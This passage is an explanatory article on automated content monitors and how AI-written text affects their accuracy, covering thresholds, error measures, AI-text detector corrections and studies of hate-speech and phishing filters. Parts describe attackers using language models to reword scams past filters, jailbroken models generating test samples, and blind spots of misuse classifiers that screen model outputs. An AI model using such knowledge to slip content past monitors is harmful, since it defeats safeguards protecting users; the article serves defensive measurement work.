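# Automated monitors that screen AI-written content

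## How automated monitors work and how AI-written material reaches them

An automated monitor is a system that reads content or activity and decides whether to allow it, flag it or block it. Examples include spam filters, the fraud checks in payment apps, the moderation systems of social platforms, and the misuse classifiers that AI companies run on their models' prompts and replies. EFF, an American digital-rights group, traces the history from spam filters and keyword lists, through tools that recognise known images of child abuse, to the AI systems that Facebook described in 2017. Platforms relied much more on automation in 2020, when the pandemic left them with fewer human moderators, and the change lasted. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that, within the area a moderation system covers, automation now decides essentially every item unless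 the law requires a person, and staff have moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the system decides them.

Designers built most of these systems to screen human writing. A growing share of their input is now AI-written, meaning that a generative model produced or substantially rewrote it. Whether that matters depends on which parts of a monitor respond to wording. Following a single item through the monitor helps show which parts do.

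### One post, from arrival to appeal

Suppose someone posts an ad on a local jobs page offering part-time work from home with good daily pay, and giving a number to message. The ad could come from a small firm or a scammer.

The monitor first turns the post into features, the properties it judges by. These might be the words, the phone number, the age of the account, or the number of similar posts that day. A language model derives its own features from raw text, but somebody still chooses what text to give it. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the content, the policy, and the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts.

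From the features comes a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the operator reads as the probability that the post breaks the rule. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for sorting low-quality items, shows how a language model can yield such a number. Just before it answers, the model holds a raw weight for "yes" and another for "no", and the score is

score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no)).

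Equal weights give 0.5. A lead of 2 for "yes" gives about 0.88.

The threshold is the score above which the monitor acts. Engineers normally choose it using a set of labelled items to meet a target, such as a maximum share of bad items missed. One threshold often isn't enough. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two. The system decides alone when a score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a person decides the rest. If the jobs post scores 0.83 and the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.95, it goes to a person.

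Scoring a post and acting on the score are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) also lists milder sanctions, including age barriers, temporary holds and warning labels. It notes that a small site without moderators may set a threshold and automatically delete posts that cross it.

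In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post to give the poster its reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. The text from the Council of the EU exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from this requirement. Online platforms, except the smallest, must also accept complaints about removals for at least six months, and may not decide them by automated means alone.

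Most people never appeal a removal, so appeals are lopsided evidence of a platform's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that they still give a useful minimum. If a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 on appeal, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standard, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. Similarly, user reports that lead to a removal give a minimum for the violations the platform missed. Because these are only minimums, a low count doesn't show that errors are rare. Both minimums assume that the second reviewer used the same evidence and rule as the first decision, and both need some allowance for mistaken reversals.

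Finally, engineers retrain the monitor using the decisions as labels. This is the weakest step in the pipeline. Meta has admitted that under an earlier way of ranking items for review, many human decisions did little to improve its technology. In fraud, labels come from investigations, and *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) reports that the labels take weeks to months to arrive and that many cases are never investigated. The labels are also a biased sample, because a post that scores 0.1 goes through without review and gets no label unless a user reports it or the operator audits a sample of passed items, as the *PinSieve* system does. If AI-written scams score low, an operator that does no such audit may never learn that the monitor is missing them.

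### Four kinds of monitor

**Trained classifiers** learn from examples. Reviewers label thousands of posts "abusive" or "not abusive", and the model learns to imitate their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the policy and has to infer the rule from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. It may therefore learn a shortcut, using a surface feature such as tone in place of the property it should judge. Classifiers run quickly and need little compute, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

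**Prompted language models** receive the policy in the prompt, alongside the content to be checked, so an operator can change a rule by editing the text. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) report in *Policy-as-Prompt* that small changes in the prompt's format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter the model's decisions, and that there is no large set of labelled examples to average out these effects. These models are also slow and expensive. In some domains, OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant content before running a reasoning model. Meta, by contrast, announced in January 2025 that language models would give a second opinion on some content, according to Bernard (2025) in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*. A guard model is a language model that developers have trained specifically to label prompts or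 responses as safe or unsafe.

**Matching** compares an item with material already on file. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, treats it as separate from prediction. A matching tool can't assess new material. The simplest version is a blocklist of words, links or addresses. Other tools compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety staff, explains that a cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, while a perceptual hash stays similar for similar pictures and so catches altered copies. Matching works very well on copies of a known image, but much less well on a scam text that a model rewords for each recipient.

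**Models of account behaviour** analyse what an account does and how it connects to others. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) surveys methods that use posting times, friend requests and the shape of the network around an account. He and Loh, who work on trust and safety at the ride-hailing company Grab, list shared devices, jailbroken phones and proxy connections as signals. Each is weak evidence alone, since families share phones and many honest people use VPNs. Together they can be strong. If 99% of a merchant's thousand payments come from jailbroken phones, for example, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Because these signals don't depend on wording, they matter more as wording becomes easier to vary.

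Large platforms combine all four. The jobs post might pass a blocklist check on its phone number, get a score from a classifier, and then have that score raised because of the account that posted it.

### The basic measures

The counts below are invented. They describe one day for a monitor that reads 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
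| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming items that are harmful, here 1%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 800 of 1,790, or about 45%. More than half of this monitor's flags are therefore mistakes, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless items.

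The F1 score combines precision and detection rate into one number from 0 to 1. It is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.57 here.

Precision and F1 both change with the base rate, even when the monitor stays the same. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is about 7% when one post in a thousand is harmful and almost 99% when half are. This matters for interpreting test results, because testers have good reason to use sets with a lot of harmful material. In a consultation on tools that detect terrorist and child-abuse content, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, acknowledged that such content is rare on most services but said it might still over-represent it in tests to check that the tools could find it. Ofcom also wanted extra "near-neighbours", harmless items that share telltale features with harmful ones. A monitor can wrongly flag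 many of these even if it rarely flags random harmless posts.

Lowering the threshold makes the monitor catch more harmful posts but also flag more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, describes a limit that no threshold removes: the tool has access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, so it may lack the deciding fact, such as whether an advertised job exists.

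Calibration is how closely a monitor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a monitor is well calibrated, nine in ten of the posts it scores at about 0.9 are harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An operator who sets a threshold at 0.9 relies on calibration, usually without rechecking it.

All these figures are specific to the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it now receives. The difference can be in the harmless items, the harmful items, or the proportion between them, and AI-written input can change any of the three.

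### Who wrote it, and whether it is harmful

Whether an AI wrote something and whether it is harmful are separate questions, but people often confuse them. The owner of a small firm may ask a chatbot to draft a job post, and the resulting post is harmless even though an AI wrote it. A scammer may type the same offer by hand. A monitor that treated AI authorship as a sign of harm would misjudge both posts.

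Some communities prohibit AI-written content as such, so they may reject even an accurate and polite answer. Gilbert (2026) is a researcher and a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, she describes keeping communities human as a new job that fell to volunteer moderators after ChatGPT appeared. Fake reviews are an intermediate case. A review is fake if the reviewer never used the product, and signs of AI writing are at best a clue to that, since genuine customers use chatbots too.

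For most monitors, then, whether AI wrote a post should not determine the decision. Operators still need to know which posts are AI-written to measure whether the monitor does worse on them, and the tools that guess at this make errors, which make the comparison less accurate.

### Three sources of AI-written input

**Ordinary people** use AI to draft, translate and tidy up what they post. Nearly all of these posts are harmless, so they mainly affect the number of false alarms. A classifier that has learned to associate smooth, generic prose with spam may flag an honest firm's advertisement. Suppose that half of the 99,000 harmless posts become AI-written and that the monitor wrongly flags 3% of those, against 1% of the rest. False alarms double from 990 to 1,980, and precision drops from 45% to 29%, even though the monitor catches as many harmful posts as before. At least some of the people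 affected will complain, so these errors tend to show up in appeals. Harmful posts that the monitor misses are harder to notice. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to put an insult politely may get it past a monitor that relies on rude words.

**Attackers** use AI to change the harmful posts that reach the monitor. A model can fix the spelling, vary the wording and write in any language, at almost no cost per message. Suppose that attackers add 1,000 AI-written scams to the 1,000 harmful posts in the table, and that the monitor catches only half of the new ones. Misses rise from 200 to 700, but precision also rises, from 45% to 57%, because a larger share of posts is now harmful. An operator who watches only precision would conclude that the monitor had improved. Attackers also respond to what the monitor does, which ordinary users mostly don't. They can send variants, see which get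 through, and send more of those. A detection rate measured in March may therefore not hold in June.

**AI systems whose own prompts or outputs a company screens** are the third source. A misuse classifier reads what goes into a model, what comes out, or the whole conversation. Every output is AI-written, so knowing that a text came from an AI doesn't help separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. A classifier trained on angry forum posts may fail to recognise harm in a calm, well-organised answer to a dangerous question, and often the answer makes sense only next to the prompt. Prompts are more mixed, since people write some and software agents write others. The company knows which model wrote the output and can generate as much test material as it likes, but each new model it releases may write differently, which would suddenly change the classifier's input. The company also loses user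 reports as a source of labels, because a user who asked for harmful instructions and got them has no reason to report the reply.

### What an operator has to answer

Regulators have begun to put questions of this sort to the makers of monitors. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) gives sample questions about where errors cluster, how a tool copes with unfamiliar data, and how its makers set confidence thresholds for different types of content. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) The British government followed on 4 September 2026 with *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). For someone whose monitor now reads a good deal of AI-written material, the questions come to something like this:

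- How much of the input does AI write, from which of the three sources, and how far off could that estimate be?
- What are the detection rate and the false positive rate on AI-written items and on human-written items, measured separately within the same policy area and language?
- Does a score of 0.9 still mean what it meant when the team chose the threshold?
- Who looks at the items that the monitor lets through, and how long do reliable labels take to arrive?
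- Which signals would still work if attackers could reword every message for free?
- If the monitor is itself a language model, does it tend to miss the same things as the model that wrote the text?
- What result would be bad enough to make the team move the threshold, retrain the monitor or replace it?

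## Estimating how much of the input is written by AI

Operators usually can't find out from the sender whether a chatbot wrote a message, so they rely on AI-text detectors, programs that score how likely a text is to be AI-written. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as the open-source tool Binoculars, need no examples and measure how predictable the text is to a language model, since AI writing tends to be more predictable. Both kinds make many mistakes on single texts, but an operator who knows how often a detector errs can correct its estimate of the AI-written share of a large collection.

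### The email study

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, did this for spam and fraud. The security company Barracuda supplied hundreds of thousands of emails that its systems had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody knew which of them an AI had written, so the researchers worked as follows:

1. They treated mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written. Whenever a detector flagged one of these emails, it was making a mistake, and the share of such mistakes gave its false positive rate.
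2. They generated a varied set of emails with language models. The share of these that a detector flagged gave its detection rate.
3. They ran three detectors over the whole period. All three showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release.
4. They based their main estimate on the most precise of the three, to keep it conservative.

Asaf Cidon and his fellow researchers estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing at least about 51% of the spam and about 14% of business email compromise, which is fraud by someone posing as a colleague or supplier. The lower share for business email compromise makes sense because writing the email is a small part of the work, so a chatbot saves these criminals less work. Cidon explains in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that they often break into a company's network first and study its finances and reporting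 lines.

Attackers used AI mostly to refine the wording of their emails. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, the AI-written emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent. Attackers also produced reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which worked best. Cidon's team found no new kinds of trickery as of spring 2025.

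### Correcting the flagged share

A detector's flags are a mixture of AI-written items that it catches and human-written items that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 40% of a sample, with a false positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%. The true share of AI-written text is then (0.40 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 49%. If the detection rate is actually 60%, the true share is (0.40 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 66%. Overestimating the detection rate by 20 points therefore moves the estimate by 17 points, whereas sampling error with a random sample of 1,000 items is about 4 points either way.

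The false positive rate affects the estimate more when AI-written text is rare. If a detector flags 3% of items and catches 80% of AI-written text, the estimated share of AI-written text is about 2.5% with a false positive rate of 1%, and zero with a false positive rate of 3%.

The uncorrected flagged share underestimates the AI-written share whenever missed AI texts outnumber wrongly flagged human texts. A precise detector rarely flags human text but may miss a good deal of AI text, so its flagged share tends to be a lower bound.

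### How far to trust the 51%

The corpus contains only mail that Barracuda had already caught. Suppose a filter catches 90% of human-written spam but only 70% of AI-written spam. If AI wrote 51% of the caught spam, it wrote about 57% of all the spam sent. If the filter is better at catching AI-written spam, 51% is an overestimate. Hao told Shein (2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors in their emails. The caught emails are good evidence about the errors, but they can't show how much spam got through. An operator can avoid this problem by sampling from everything that arrives, including what the monitor allows.

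The detection rate is also uncertain, because the researchers measured it on emails they generated themselves, and attackers may use other models and prompts. Newer models add to the uncertainty. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of AI-written websites, reports that the open-source detectors it used fail to identify text from the newest models, and that a commercial detector would have cost over 300 times more. If a detector's flagged share stays at 40% for a year while its detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, AI use appears flat even though it has risen from 49% to 66%.

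The false positive rate has a similar weakness, since it is reliable only if people in 2025 wrote the same kinds of message, in much the same style, as people in 2022. A service that opened after ChatGPT's release has no archive of messages from before then, and would need to collect human writing under supervision.

Estimates also depend on whether text polished by AI counts as written by AI, and detectors vary widely in how often they flag such text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model. An open classifier from the company Pangram flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore report very different shares if they used different detectors. Polished text usually belongs in a monitor operator's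 count, because polishing changes the wording that the monitor reads. Anyone who reports a share should say which definition they used.

### Harmless content on the web

Malicious email is a special case. False alarms come from harmless material, and the best independent measurements of how much of it is written by AI come from the public web but give conflicting results.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, randomly sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. Pangram's open detector flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, using the same archive and detector, and added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages containing English. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated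 or AI-edited text. For pages only in English the figure was 33%, more than three times Pew's.

Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew reported the flagged share without correcting it for detector error, but this explains only a little of the gap between 10% and 33%. According to Pew Research Center, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text, though at a different threshold. With those two rates, the formula corrects Pew's 10% to about 13%. A corrected figure of 33% would require the detector to catch only about 28% of AI-written pages. Part of the remaining gap may come from what each team counted as a page. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about four in ten of the pages in the archive. Their estimate is probably the better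 guide to pages with real prose on them, because they measured both false positives and missed detections and included the uncertainty in their result.

Their checks on the detectors are at least as useful to an operator as their main estimate. They set the open Pangram detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on a standard test set of English human writing. It then flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages from the same period in English and another language. To check that these were mistakes, they ran a newer commercial Pangram model on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. The errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. Suppose the open detector flags 30% of some set of bilingual pages and catches 72.5% of AI-written text. The formula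 gives a true AI-written share of 41% using the test set's 1% false positive rate, but only 3% using the measured 28.5%.

Detection rates can also mislead. The open Pangram detector did nearly perfectly on one test set because it had trained on similar data from the same source. Including that set would have raised its measured detection rate from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of AI-written pages by roughly a fifth. The detector caught only 36% of AI-written text in languages other than English.

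A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Pew found that the open detector and Pangram's commercial one agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are human-written, and Pew's agreement score (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61) implies that the two would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Both detectors also come from the same company. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram's commercial model out of their estimate because it tended to miss the same AI-written texts as the open one. Binoculars works on a different principle, and its false positives on human text overlapped with the open model's no more than chance would predict, but the two still missed some of the same AI-written texts.

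He and Govindan classified whole websites by scoring 15 pages from each and measuring the spread of the scores. Their method missed about 15% of AI-dominated sites when it used one page per site and 1.5% when it used 15. They found that AI text dominated 20.9% of sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022, and they call this a lower bound. The same approach might work for accounts that post often. It would help little with a scam that arrives as one short text from a new number, and detectors are weakest on short texts. In one test that He and Govindan cite, Binoculars missed 4% of AI-written passages of 256 tokens (word fragments) and 20% of passages of 128 tokens.

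A single figure for the web also hides large differences between domains. Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share at 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .gov and .edu pages. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, so an estimate goes out of date within months.

Monitors read new posts, so the share of AI writing among recent pages is closer to what they would face than the share across the whole web, which includes many old pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. This figure covers only pages that carry a publication date, which make up 10% to 15% of all pages and are not a random sample. Fortune (2026) did not mention this restriction and reported the figure as a share of all pages published since the release.

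### Social platforms

For social platforms, the available 2026 figures come from companies that sell detectors. The most detailed are Pangram's. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the data as 1,002,627 posts that users of Pangram's browser extension saw and agreed to share. The Decoder gives the share that Pangram's commercial detector classified as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

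| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

These are shares of the posts that people with an AI-detecting extension scrolled past. They may follow unusual accounts, and each platform's ranking system had already filtered what they saw. The count excludes posts under 50 words, which would make up most of the traffic on many services.

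Other sellers report different figures. Originality.ai classified 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts as likely AI, but its sample was 3,368 posts from 99 influential profiles. Gilbert cites GPTZero's estimate that AI generated around 16% of the internet. The sellers agree that LinkedIn's share is high, and the ranking of platforms is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of human text as AI-written. The exact rate hardly matters for LinkedIn, but it matters a great deal for Reddit replies, 98.1% of which Pangram classed as human-written. If the real false positive rate were 1%, about half of the remaining 1.9% would be mistakes.

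The Reddit figures also show why an operator should estimate the share separately for each type of content. The estimated share was 4.4% overall but 11.6% for posts that start a thread. An operator who applied the overall figure to those posts would expect well under half of the AI-written material actually there.

### One flagged text

None of these corrections helps classify an individual item. The formula works because errors average out over thousands of texts, but it doesn't identify which flags were wrong. In an example from He and Govindan, if AI dominates 5% of sites and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, about one flagged site in six is a mistake, even if the detector catches every AI-dominated site.

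Such mistakes can be serious for writers. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues note that nobody has settled the matter. People make such mistakes too. Gilbert writes that AskHistorians moderators have sometimes banned real people they took for bots, and that people accused of using AI are often learners of English or people with disabilities.

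## Testing detection rates on human-written and AI-written text

An operator can test whether a monitor does worse on AI-written messages by using messages whose origin is already known. The usual way to get them is to collect messages that people wrote and have language models rewrite them. Sorting past traffic with an AI-text detector is less reliable, because the detector would mislabel some messages, and the languages and templates that cause those errors may also cause errors in the monitor.

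### Building a fair test

The human-written and AI-written halves of a test set should differ as little as possible except in who wrote them. Research datasets often contain other differences. For example, *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested classifiers on harmless emails from 1997 to 2002 and phishing emails from 2005 to 2024. A classifier can score well on such data by learning which words were common in each period. Comparing human spam from 2010 with AI-written spam from this year creates the same problem.

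For *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) started with 3,300 real emails labelled as phishing, spam or valid. They generated six AI-written variants of each, in three lengths, naming either well-known or invented organisations. Every variant kept the purpose and label of its original, so if a monitor treats the variants differently from the originals, the topic is unlikely to be the reason.

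An operator can adapt the method as follows:

1. Collect human-written items from the monitor's own traffic, both harmful and harmless. Include harmless items that resemble harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine security warnings.
2. Have models from several companies rewrite every item, including the harmless ones. Add some items that the models write from scratch, because a rewrite inherits the structure of its original.
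3. Give originals and rewrites the same formatting. Toth and colleagues' variants came out as clean text, while some of the originals contained encoding errors and leftover HTML, so their comparison partly measures the effect of cleaning.
4. Have people label the rewrites again without telling them who wrote what. Rewriting can remove the harm, and a monitor that allows a harmless rewrite has made no mistake.
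5. Run everything through the monitor at its live threshold. If the monitor is a language model, run the originals twice, to see how many decisions change when the text stays the same.
6. Report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately for human writing and for each generator.

The fourth step matters more than it may seem. In an evasion experiment by the HateBench team, whose test is described below, fewer than half of the hateful posts that a small model paraphrased were still equally hateful. Rewriting also copies label errors. One email in Toth and colleagues' collection was labelled "phishing" but was actually a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and all six variants got the same wrong label. If a monitor gets an item and every rewrite of it wrong, someone should check the label.

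Pairing each original with its rewrite also gives a more precise answer from the same number of items. Suppose a monitor catches 400 of 500 harmful originals and 380 of their rewrites, so that the detection rate falls from 80% to 76%. Treated as two unrelated samples, these figures give a margin of error of about 5 points on the 4-point drop, which could therefore be chance. With pairs, the tester can count the decisions that changed. If the monitor lost *b* items after rewriting and gained *c*, out of *n* pairs, then

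drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 50 lost and 30 gained, the margin of error (about twice the standard error) is 3.5 points, so the drop is probably real. The same calculation works for false alarms on the harmless pairs.

### HateBench

The most detailed comparison for hate speech comes from Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*. They gave six language models short prompts about 34 identity groups. Half the prompts were negative and half were neutral or positive. They ran each prompt normally and with two jailbreaks, instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. Two researchers labelled each reply and a third settled disagreements. After discarding refusals, they had 7,838 samples, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 not.

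They then tested eight hate-speech classifiers, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and Meta's LFTW. The table shows the F1 scores on human text and on text from two of the six generators. Each score is a macro-average, the mean of the F1 score for finding hateful items and the F1 score for finding harmless ones.

| Classifier | Human text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.679 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
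| Moderation | 0.632 | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.595 | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.543 | 0.700 | 0.584 |
| LFTW | 0.660 | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| TweetHate | 0.742 | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| HSBERT | 0.548 | 0.813 | 0.606 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.558 | 0.773 | 0.613 |

Most classifiers scored higher on AI-written text than on human-written text. This was true in 46 of the 48 combinations of eight classifiers and six generators. The exceptions were Perspective on GPT-4 and, narrowly, TweetHate on Meta's OPT.

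Every classifier did worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. TweetHate's score barely changed, while Perspective's fell from 0.878 to 0.621. Perspective's score fell because it wrongly flagged more harmless text, not because it missed more hate speech. Its false positive rate rose from 18.5% on GPT-3.5's samples to 53.7% on GPT-4's. The published F1 scores and sample counts imply that its detection rate also rose, from about 94% to about 98%.

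A small part of the fall in Perspective's F1 score comes from the mix of samples. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 samples were hateful, against 31% of the GPT-4 samples, and F1 depends on that share. If Perspective's error rates had stayed the same, the new mix would have lowered its score to about 0.84. False alarms account for the rest of the fall.

Shen and colleagues found a likely cause in GPT-4's language. Profanity appeared in 53% of its harmless samples, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, often to emphasize a neutral or friendly statement. GPT-4 also used a more varied vocabulary and wrote text that was harder to read. Jailbreaks may explain some of the profanity, since about half of the harmless samples in HateBench came from jailbroken models. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post is unlikely to get swearing back, so the 53.7% is a poor guide to how Perspective treats polished posts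 from ordinary users.

The comparison between human and AI text is weaker than the one between generators. The human samples were comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, taken from another dataset and labelled by different people. The AI samples came from six blunt prompts that each named a group, and hate that names its target and insults it directly is probably easier to recognise than a sarcastic reply in a thread. All six generators had the same prompts, so differences between them are easier to interpret, but labelling was less reliable for some models because the labellers agreed much less often about OPT's output than about GPT-4's.

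The generators are also old. GPT-4 was the newest, and four of the six were small open models with about 7 billion parameters. These scores are a poor guide to how a classifier will handle text from a 2026 model. They still illustrate a current risk, which is that a new generator can drastically change a classifier's false positive rate while its detection rate looks fine.

### Learning to distrust AI writing

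Perspective reacted to words that often accompany hate. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* how a classifier can also learn to treat AI style itself as a sign of harm, if that rule works on its training data.

The researchers started with true and false news articles written by people, and had ChatGPT write more false articles from the titles and summaries of the human-written false ones. They trained ten classifiers on these three groups, which included no AI-written true articles. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles and added those to the test. The table shows the share of each group that one classifier, RoBERTa-large, judged correctly on a set of mainly celebrity news.

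| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| True articles | 81% | 24% |
| Fake articles | 78% | 99.9% |

The classifier caught nearly every AI-written fake, but it also labeled 76% of the AI-written true articles as fake. All ten classifiers had this problem to some degree. On the celebrity set, the best one correctly classified only 58% of the AI-written true articles.

The classifiers had learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign that an article was fake. It is hard to tell from the text whether a story about a celebrity divorce is true, but ChatGPT's style is easy to recognise, and every training article in that style was fake, so the shortcut never caused an error in training. A test with AI-written fakes but no AI-written true articles would also have missed the problem, because the classifiers would have scored almost perfectly on its AI-written text.

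An operator could easily build the same shortcut by accident. Suppose a fraud team adds this year's AI-written scams to its training data and keeps its harmless examples from 2021. In the combined data, nearly everything that reads like chatbot writing is a scam. The retrained monitor will catch more scams in testing, but it will also start to flag advertisements that small firms wrote with a chatbot.

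As a remedy, Su and colleagues added AI-paraphrased true articles to the training data, so that AI style no longer predicted the label. RoBERTa-large then judged 91% of AI-written true articles correctly, up from 24%. Its accuracy on human-written fakes also rose, from 78% to 84%, presumably because it had to rely more on other features. All ten classifiers improved on both groups in the celebrity set. On a much smaller set of political news, one classifier's accuracy on human-written fakes fell by 3 points.

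The opposite approach, removing the features that differed most between human and AI writing, worked less well. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, caught 54% of human-written fakes, up from 47%. However, it got worse on AI-written fakes and on human-written true articles, and its overall accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Some of the features that reveal an AI author evidently also help to identify false stories.

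Su and colleagues generated both the training and the test articles with only the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Their remedy trained the classifiers to recognize true news from that model, but the classifiers might still wrongly flag true news from another. An operator who adopts the remedy should include several generators and repeat the test when a popular new model comes out.

### Phishing filters

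In email security, the main fear is missed attacks. The largest reported drops in accuracy come from tests that changed much more than whether a person or an AI wrote the emails. For E-PhishGen, Pajola and colleagues had language models invent email users and write about 16,000 phishing and harmless messages for them. According to Toth and colleagues, traditional machine-learning classifiers trained on older public collections, most of which date from before 2010, lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on these messages. Because the messages also differed in period, topic and sender, the result is better evidence that old training data is inadequate than that AI-written phishing is harder to detect.

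Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, found even larger effects with targeted attacks. They had a language model use the public profiles of 681 researchers to infer each person's interests, choose a real organisation to match, and write an invitation posing as that organisation, producing 14,672 emails in total. ChatSpamDetector, a filter built on GPT-4, caught 99% of the phishing in a standard collection of real attacks but only 59% of the invitations. The detection rate of Rspamd, a widely used open-source filter, fell from 50% to 0.3%. The paper's own system, also called PiMRef, checks whether the sender's address belongs to the organisation the email claims to come from. It caught 91% of the real attacks and 99% of the invitations.

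HelpHed, an academic filter, has two versions that use the same features but combine the outputs of two models in different ways. One version caught none of the invitations and the other caught 99.7%. Liu and colleagues found that HelpHed relies heavily on how an email's header describes its encoding. They had to generate the test emails' headers themselves, so both results may be due more to the headers than to the text.

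The prompts in this test asked for ordinary invitations, so each email reads much like a genuine one, and the fraud lies in the sender's address. A filter that flags such text will also flag real invitations. Liu and colleagues measured false alarms on an older set of ordinary mail, where PiMRef wrongly flagged 1.2% and the more successful HelpHed 15%. Neither figure shows how often the filters would flag an honest invitation that a conference organiser wrote with a chatbot.

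#### Changing only the generator

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of phishing research with its own experiments, provides a cleaner test. A revised version uses 2026 models such as GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues ran ten existing phishing filters, five academic and five industrial, without retraining them. They scored each filter with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 being no better than chance.

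Nine of the ten filters scored lower on AI-written email than on human-written email. SecureNet, the best on human email, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues warn that the two kinds of email came from different datasets, so differences other than who wrote the email may also have affected the scores.

They therefore kept the prompts and the procedure the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing emails. The detection rate of every filter changed, and not in the same direction. The scores of three of the filters show the pattern:

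| Filter | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
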